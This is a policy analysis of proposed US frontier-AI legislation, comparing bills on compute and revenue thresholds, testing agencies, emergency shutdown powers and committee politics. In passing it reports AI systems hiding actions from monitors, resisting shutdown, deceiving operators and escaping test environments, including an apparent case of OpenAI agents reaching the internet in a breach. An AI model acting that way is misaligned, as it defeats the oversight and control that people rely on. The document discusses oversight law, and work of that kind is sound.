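| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with heavier duties for bigger companies | Nobody; developers apply the Act's numbers to their own records | Developers, with licensed private verifiers for the biggest | Commerce Secretary, by emergency order | Commerce, but only upward |
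| American AI Security Act | Foundation models covered by Commerce regulations | Commerce, through its regulations | NSA | NSA, in effect, until it finishes its review or runs out of time | Commerce |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Operators of systems that took over $100 million of computing and earned them at least $500 million the year before | Operators apply the numbers; Homeland Security sets the computing price | Nobody | Homeland Security, but only after an incident | Homeland Security, every year |
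| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Developers above a compute threshold | Developers apply the threshold | Energy Department | Release is unlawful until the developer complies | Congress, with a plan from Energy |
| Cantwell's principles | Frontier models | NIST, through its standards | Government and private testers | Undecided | NIST |
| Anthropic's draft | In its June framework, developers above 10^25 operations that pass a revenue or research-spending test | Developers apply the numbers | Developers and registered outside evaluators | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | In the June framework, an agency that reviews the criteria yearly |

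### Commerce and licensed verifiers

The most detailed text is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced on July 23. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and three tiers of duties:

- Any developer that has trained or begun training a model above 10^26 operations must publish a report on each new model by the time it releases it. It must also report critical safety incidents to Commerce within 72 hours.
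- A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. It must also publish a safety framework, hire an independent auditor every year, and normally report to Commerce every three months on risks from models it uses internally.
- A "very large" developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. It must also hire a private verifier that Commerce has licensed.

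The bill counts spending regardless of how a company accounts for it, so the company could not lower its total by spreading the cost of its chips over several years.

The auditor checks whether a developer has followed its own framework, while the verifier judges whether that framework is good enough. The verifier must decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as a material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. Two competent verifiers could easily disagree about this. Verifiers would report at least every six months to Commerce and the developer at the same time, so a developer could not hide a bad result. Commerce could demand an extra assessment at any time, but the bill does not require a government laboratory to test any model and gives no role to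 the NSA, CISA or CAISI.

The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's release, development or internal use if the model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order could take effect immediately, without a hearing if the danger was urgent enough, and last up to 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new one. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary but could overrule them.

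Under this procedure, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick would have had to describe the problem behind the Fable shutdown in June "with reasonable particularity" and state what would end the order. The models might not have returned sooner, because courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds until a final order replaced it, and the June controls lasted only eighteen days.

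The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. This would limit improvised orders, but only those issued on that ground. Lutnick's letter cited foreign military intelligence users, and his successors could argue that a similar letter addressed a different danger. The clause would also do little about unenforceable requests like the one OpenAI received over GPT-5.6.

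Supporters think any procedure would be better than none. In a commentary on the June draft, the Institute for Law & AI called for legislation as soon as possible because officials were using powers not designed for frontier AI and giving the affected company no due process. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the institute, called the July version "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases, but he also wanted some flaws fixed. Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, argued in a release from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office that basing coverage on development spending spares startups.

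Most of the opposition has been about state laws. The bill would stop states from imposing new requirements on developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, called the June draft's broader three-year ban on state laws a "generational mistake", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). ARI thought the July text was better but still needed major changes (*FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, 2026). Some conservatives also dislike preemption. Representative Chip Roy called it a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

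Trahan tries to meet this objection in her revised bill. According to her November 19 outline, the bill would preserve state laws that protect the public more than the federal law does and override only the weaker ones. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, add that the new version would expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. None of these reported changes would alter who has the power to test or block a model.

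Obernolte had not endorsed the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. She had not released the full text by November 29, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). CCIA wants a single national standard. Using the group's own assumptions, its chief economist estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. A federal minimum would leave in place much of the variation between states that CCIA's members want Congress to remove.

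### An NSA review before release

The American AI Security Act is the only one of the six bills that would require developers to give an intelligence agency, the NSA, access to a model before customers get it. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced it on November 10. MeriTalk reports that developers would also have to give the NSA information about the model's training, safety tests and deployment plans, and do so again after substantial modifications.

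This design would let a government expert see the model while there is still time to fix it. By contrast, the FRONTIER Act's verifiers might report only every six months, and a leading laboratory could release three or four models in that time. But the NSA's review could delay releases. With its extension, the review could last 60 days, longer than the median of 49 days between a leading laboratory's releases, so the NSA might often be reviewing two models from the same company at once.

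The deadline would protect developers from an agency that never answers, because they could release the model if the government did not finish in time. But it would also give the NSA a reason to issue cautious recommendations on day 59 when it was short of staff, because it would lose its influence if it did nothing. Commerce's regulations would therefore need to define a valid recommendation and specify who settles disputes about one.

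### A shutdown after an incident

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, take almost the opposite approach. Their House bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would require companies to be able to stop their systems, cut off users and suspend suspicious accounts, but it provides for no testing before release. Companies would have 15 days to report a "covered incident", after which Homeland Security, acting through the CISA Director, could order a slowdown or shutdown. The department would first have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence.

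Covered incidents include disasters, such as unintended conduct that kills ten people or causes $100 million in damage. They also include incidents that cause no harm, such as a system hiding one of its actions from a monitor or resisting a lawful instruction to shut down. These harmless incidents could be frequent and minor, so the requirement that an order be proportionate to the incident would matter a great deal.

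Lieu calls the bill "a common sense idea". It is less intrusive than a licence, because a company whose systems behave well need only keep the ability to shut them down. Officials would also have to consider backups and whether shutting down a system would disrupt critical infrastructure. However, Homeland Security could not act on a test result. Even if testers showed that a model could break into power companies, the department would have to wait until the model did something in the real world.

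A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider an order, which would stay in force in the meantime. If the department didn't respond within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could then go to the federal appeals court in Washington. Defying an order could cost $20 million a day.

### The Energy Department, NIST and a federal judge

A bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would put the Energy Department in charge of testing. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers above a compute threshold would have to take part in an evaluation programme, and those that released a model without complying would face steep daily fines. The department would also draw up a plan for permanent federal oversight. The bill is closer to a conventional licensing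 system than the FRONTIER Act is, because developers would have to satisfy a government programme before releasing a model. The testing role would suit the department's nuclear expertise, but its laboratories would have to build a large capacity for cyber testing.

Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wants NIST to write standards and wants the government and private groups to test models continuously against them. In Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), an aide suggested a sensible division of the tests by subject. National security experts might test whether a model can help design a biological or nuclear weapon, while private testers might examine whether agents deceive their operators or escape their test environments. Cantwell's principles leave open what happens when a model fails, and the aide mentioned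 only possible civil or criminal penalties.

Anthropic's draft would require developers to publish safety plans and submit to regular reviews by outside evaluators registered with Commerce. The government could stop a model only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The FRONTIER Act sets nearly the same thresholds for harm but also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as serious crimes that a model commits by itself.

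The larger difference is that the FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary stop a model first and defend the decision later, while Anthropic's draft requires Commerce to persuade a federal judge in Washington before it can stop one. Under the draft, no other agency may suspend a model. A judge can issue a temporary order within a day or so when the evidence is clear, so the delay need not be dangerous, but officials would have to explain a classified finding quickly to someone without technical training. Anthropic, whose models the government had shut down without a hearing, has an obvious interest in this safeguard. When the draft leaked in October, safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, The Next Web reported.

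Other members want to go further or take a different approach. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new federal agency exists. Senator Mark Warner proposes a NIST-led process for testing and verifying models, and a ban on software designed to bypass their safety controls.

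### Four invented cases

Four hypothetical models show where the definitions succeed and fail:

1. A large laboratory has earned $12 billion and spent $30 billion on AI development in three years. It releases a model trained with 10^27 operations.
2. A startup with no revenue has spent $20 million. It releases a small model, trained with 3 × 10^24 operations, that is excellent at hacking.
3. A Chinese company publishes the weights of a model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations.
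4. The large laboratory trains another model with 10^27 operations and uses it only internally.

| Proposal | Large laboratory's release | Startup's hacking model | Chinese open-weight model | Unreleased model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Yes | No | On paper | Yes |
| American AI Security Act | Yes, under any plausible regulations | Only if the regulations reach it | On paper, if the regulations reach it | No |
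| AI Kill Switch Act | Probably not in its first year | No | Only through a company that earns enough from hosting it | No |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Yes | No | On paper | Not before release |
| Cantwell's principles | Yes | Depends on NIST's standards | In principle | Probably |
| Anthropic's draft | Yes | No | On paper, if the company is big enough | Partly |

The proposals that rely on compute or money would not cover the startup. Nor would the FRONTIER Act's emergency powers, which apply only to models above 10^26 operations. Commerce could set a capability threshold by regulation under the American AI Security Act, but the startup's product would also have to count as a foundation model, and a specialised hacking tool may not be general enough. The June executive order would suit this case better because its threshold depends on cyber ability, provided the startup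 volunteered the model for review.

The FRONTIER Act counts the operations used in the original training run as well as in later modifications. A small company could therefore become a frontier developer by spending a few thousand dollars to fine-tune someone else's model, if that model was trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. A more dangerous model built cheaply from scratch would not be covered.

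The Chinese company falls within several of the definitions, but American officials would struggle to enforce them. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer operating in foreign commerce would have to give the Commerce Department a transparency report. An emergency order would also bind anyone who knowingly acted with the developer to distribute the model, but copies already on private computers would keep working. The Kill Switch Act could apply to an American cloud company that offered the model as a service, but only if that company had earned $500 million from it in the previous year. Gottheimer's separate bill, the China FIREWALL Act, would keep Chinese open-weight models off government devices but would not restrict their use by anyone else.

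The FRONTIER Act would provide the strongest oversight of unreleased models. Its quarterly reports, verifier assessments and emergency orders would all cover internal use. Anthropic's draft would let a court halt a model's use as well as its release. It would also have evaluators review the developer's models, but the government would not test those models. Under Gottheimer's bill, the NSA would begin its review only when a developer prepares to deploy a model.

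Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, but Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) questions whether the bill would cover the breach. First, the bill covers systems that a company offers to others, and the model was unreleased. Second, covered incidents must happen outside structured testing. A lawyer could answer the second point, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment" and OpenAI had lost control of its environment, but the first is harder to get around.

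The FRONTIER Act would have required OpenAI to report the breach, since "loss of control" counts as a critical safety incident even if it starts in a test. A developer would have to report within 72 hours of having enough facts for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. OpenAI connected the breach to its own agents on July 20 and disclosed it the next day, within the limit. But in late May one of its teams had seen agents reaching the internet, and the bill does not define loss of control, so OpenAI could have disputed whether the 72 hours began then. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a co-sponsor, wants to add requirements for containing models during development (Kelley 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Such requirements might prevent escapes instead of only requiring developers to report them.

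### Last year's revenue and this year's model

The Kill Switch Act's revenue test could miss a new system when people know least about it. The test requires the operator to have earned at least $500 million "from such technology" in the previous calendar year, and a system released this year would have had no revenue then.

Suppose a company launches a system in November 2027 that earns $300 million by the end of that year and $4 billion in 2028. The test uses the previous year's revenue, which would be too low throughout 2028, so coverage would begin in January 2029, fourteen months after launch. At one release every 49 days, the company would have released about eight newer models by then. It might also have retired the first model, in which case the law would never have covered that model.

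"Such technology" could also be read more broadly to mean all of a company's covered systems together, so that an older product's revenue would bring the new one under the bill. Homeland Security could adopt that reading in its first rule, or Congress could write it into the bill, but a company's first product would still be left out.

Obernolte and Trahan's June draft used a developer's total revenue in the previous calendar year, which avoids the problem for established companies. The FRONTIER Act improves on this by using a rolling 36-month period and checking it every month. But a developer must meet both the revenue and the spending thresholds, so a laboratory that had spent $4 billion on AI and earned $20 million would stay in the lowest tier. It would not need a safety framework, an annual audit or quarterly reports on internal use, and if it released nothing, Commerce would normally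 hear from it only after an incident. Requiring developers to meet only one of the thresholds would solve this, but it would also cover a company with $50 million in revenue and little AI spending, so the revenue threshold would have to rise.

### Letting the threshold change

All these numbers will go out of date. Congress can give an agency the power to revise them, set review dates, make the law expire, or combine these methods.

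The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary raise its compute and money thresholds but not lower them. Supporters can reasonably argue that this prevents a regulator from gradually extending its reach to small companies, and that frontier models keep using more compute. But the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling. If it halved every year, a dangerous ability that took 2 × 10^26 operations in 2027 would take 5 × 10^25 in 2029, half the current threshold, and the Under Secretary could not lower the threshold to cover it. The bill also tells the Under Secretary to aim for the level that best covers risky models, taking better methods into account, which would often require lowering the thresholds.

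Reviews must take place at least every two years, and a change takes effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. Compute for frontier models is growing fivefold a year, so the largest training runs could grow more than fiftyfold over those two and a half years. The Under Secretary could act sooner, but an official facing lawsuits and lobbying may well wait for the deadline.

Homeland Security would have far more freedom under the Kill Switch Act. Starting 90 days after the bill becomes law, it would have to rewrite the definitions of covered companies and systems every year, and could broaden or narrow them. It could also replace the dollar figures with a capability threshold. The factors it would have to consider include the burden on small businesses, a system's abilities, and any other factor it finds relevant.

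That last phrase gives the department wide discretion. A Secretary could set the threshold just high enough to exempt a favoured company, and a court might find that Congress had left too much of the basic choice to the agency. Developers would also have trouble planning a model that takes more than a year to build. The work would fall to CISA, which is understaffed. Agencies often need a year or more to draft a major rule, take comments and defend it in court, so an annual rewrite might become a hurried renewal of the previous year's numbers.

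An expiry date makes Congress itself revise a law. The June draft's ban on state laws would have ended after three years, but the July bill's ban has no end date. An expiry date suits AI because nobody can predict what models will be like in 2030, but Congress often misses its own deadlines. Roll Call notes that political objections to CISA have held up a long-term renewal of the 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information. If an AI law lapsed the same way, an unrelated dispute would end developers' duties.

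A safer arrangement would let Commerce raise or lower the threshold within limits that Congress sets, with published reasons and a fixed review date. It could also let officials designate a single model below the threshold on strong evidence, as the European Commission can. That would cover the startup's hacking model without covering every company of the same size.

### Committees and the choice of agency

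In the House, the Speaker sends a bill to the committees responsible for its subject, so the sponsor's choice of department affects which committees control the bill. The Kill Switch Act would amend the Homeland Security Act and went to the Homeland Security Committee. Gottheimer's bill went to Energy and Commerce and, because of the NSA's role, to Intelligence, of which he is a member. The FRONTIER Act went to Energy and Commerce and to Science, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Members whose committee oversees an agency can question its officials for years, which gives them a reason to prefer that agency. The FRONTIER Act also lists the committees that would receive notice of each emergency order, which in the House are Energy and Commerce and Judiciary.

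Legislators do not always choose an agency that their own committee oversees. Warner may soon chair the Senate Intelligence Committee, yet he would have NIST lead the testing. Choosing NIST is easier in the Senate because Cantwell's committee covers both NIST and most commercial regulation, while the House divides those subjects between committees.

The division of jurisdiction among House committees makes it harder to pass a bill that shares testing among agencies. A bill that had the NSA write cyber tests, the Energy Department write nuclear tests and CAISI combine the results could need approval from four or five committees. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena 2026) reports that the 269-page June draft would have gone to as many as eight committees, so it was split into 11 bills. Those assigned to the Science Committee moved quickly. The safety provisions went to Energy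 and Commerce, where Obernolte was still hoping in September for a November hearing.

Splitting the package also put the tester and the regulator in separate bills. Obernolte's bill to write CAISI into law cleared the Science Committee in June, Roll Call reported, while the FRONTIER Act is still in another committee and gives CAISI no role. Congress could pass either without the other. The result might be a permanent testing centre whose findings are not binding, or a regulator that depends on private verifiers because its own department's testers are covered by the other bill.

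A single AI committee could bring together work now split among several committees, and Democrats have been arguing about whether to create one since they won both houses in November. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, declined in October to rule out a select committee. According to Lau and colleagues, Semafor has since reported that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against it to protect their jurisdictions. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen backed a joint committee with members from both houses, but he lost the leadership election on December 1 to Chuck Schumer, who has not taken a position.

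The effect of such a committee would depend on its powers. Most select committees can investigate and make recommendations but cannot send bills to the floor, so existing committees would keep control of legislation. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which Congress created in 1946, could both investigate and send bills to the floor. It developed deep expertise and brought nuclear policy under one committee, but critics came to see it as too close to the agency it oversaw, and Congress abolished it in 1977. A permanent AI committee could develop similar expertise and draw the same criticism.

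### The annual defence bill

Members who cannot get a bill through committee often try to attach it to the annual defence authorisation, which Congress almost always passes. This year the strongest push has been to add chip controls. Jeffries and the current Speaker, Mike Johnson, both support adding restrictions on sales to China. One proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips and remote access to them.

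Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks also filed an amendment on collaboration over adversarial threats and AI security risks. It defines the antitrust laws, which suggests that its sponsors want competing companies to be able to share warnings without legal trouble. According to GovInfo, the Senate ordered the amendment to lie on the table, so senators could call it up later but had not adopted it. Neither the chip provisions nor this amendment would decide which American models the government tests. Tighter chip controls might still slow the development of foreign open-weight models, which would be hard to reach under any of the six proposals.
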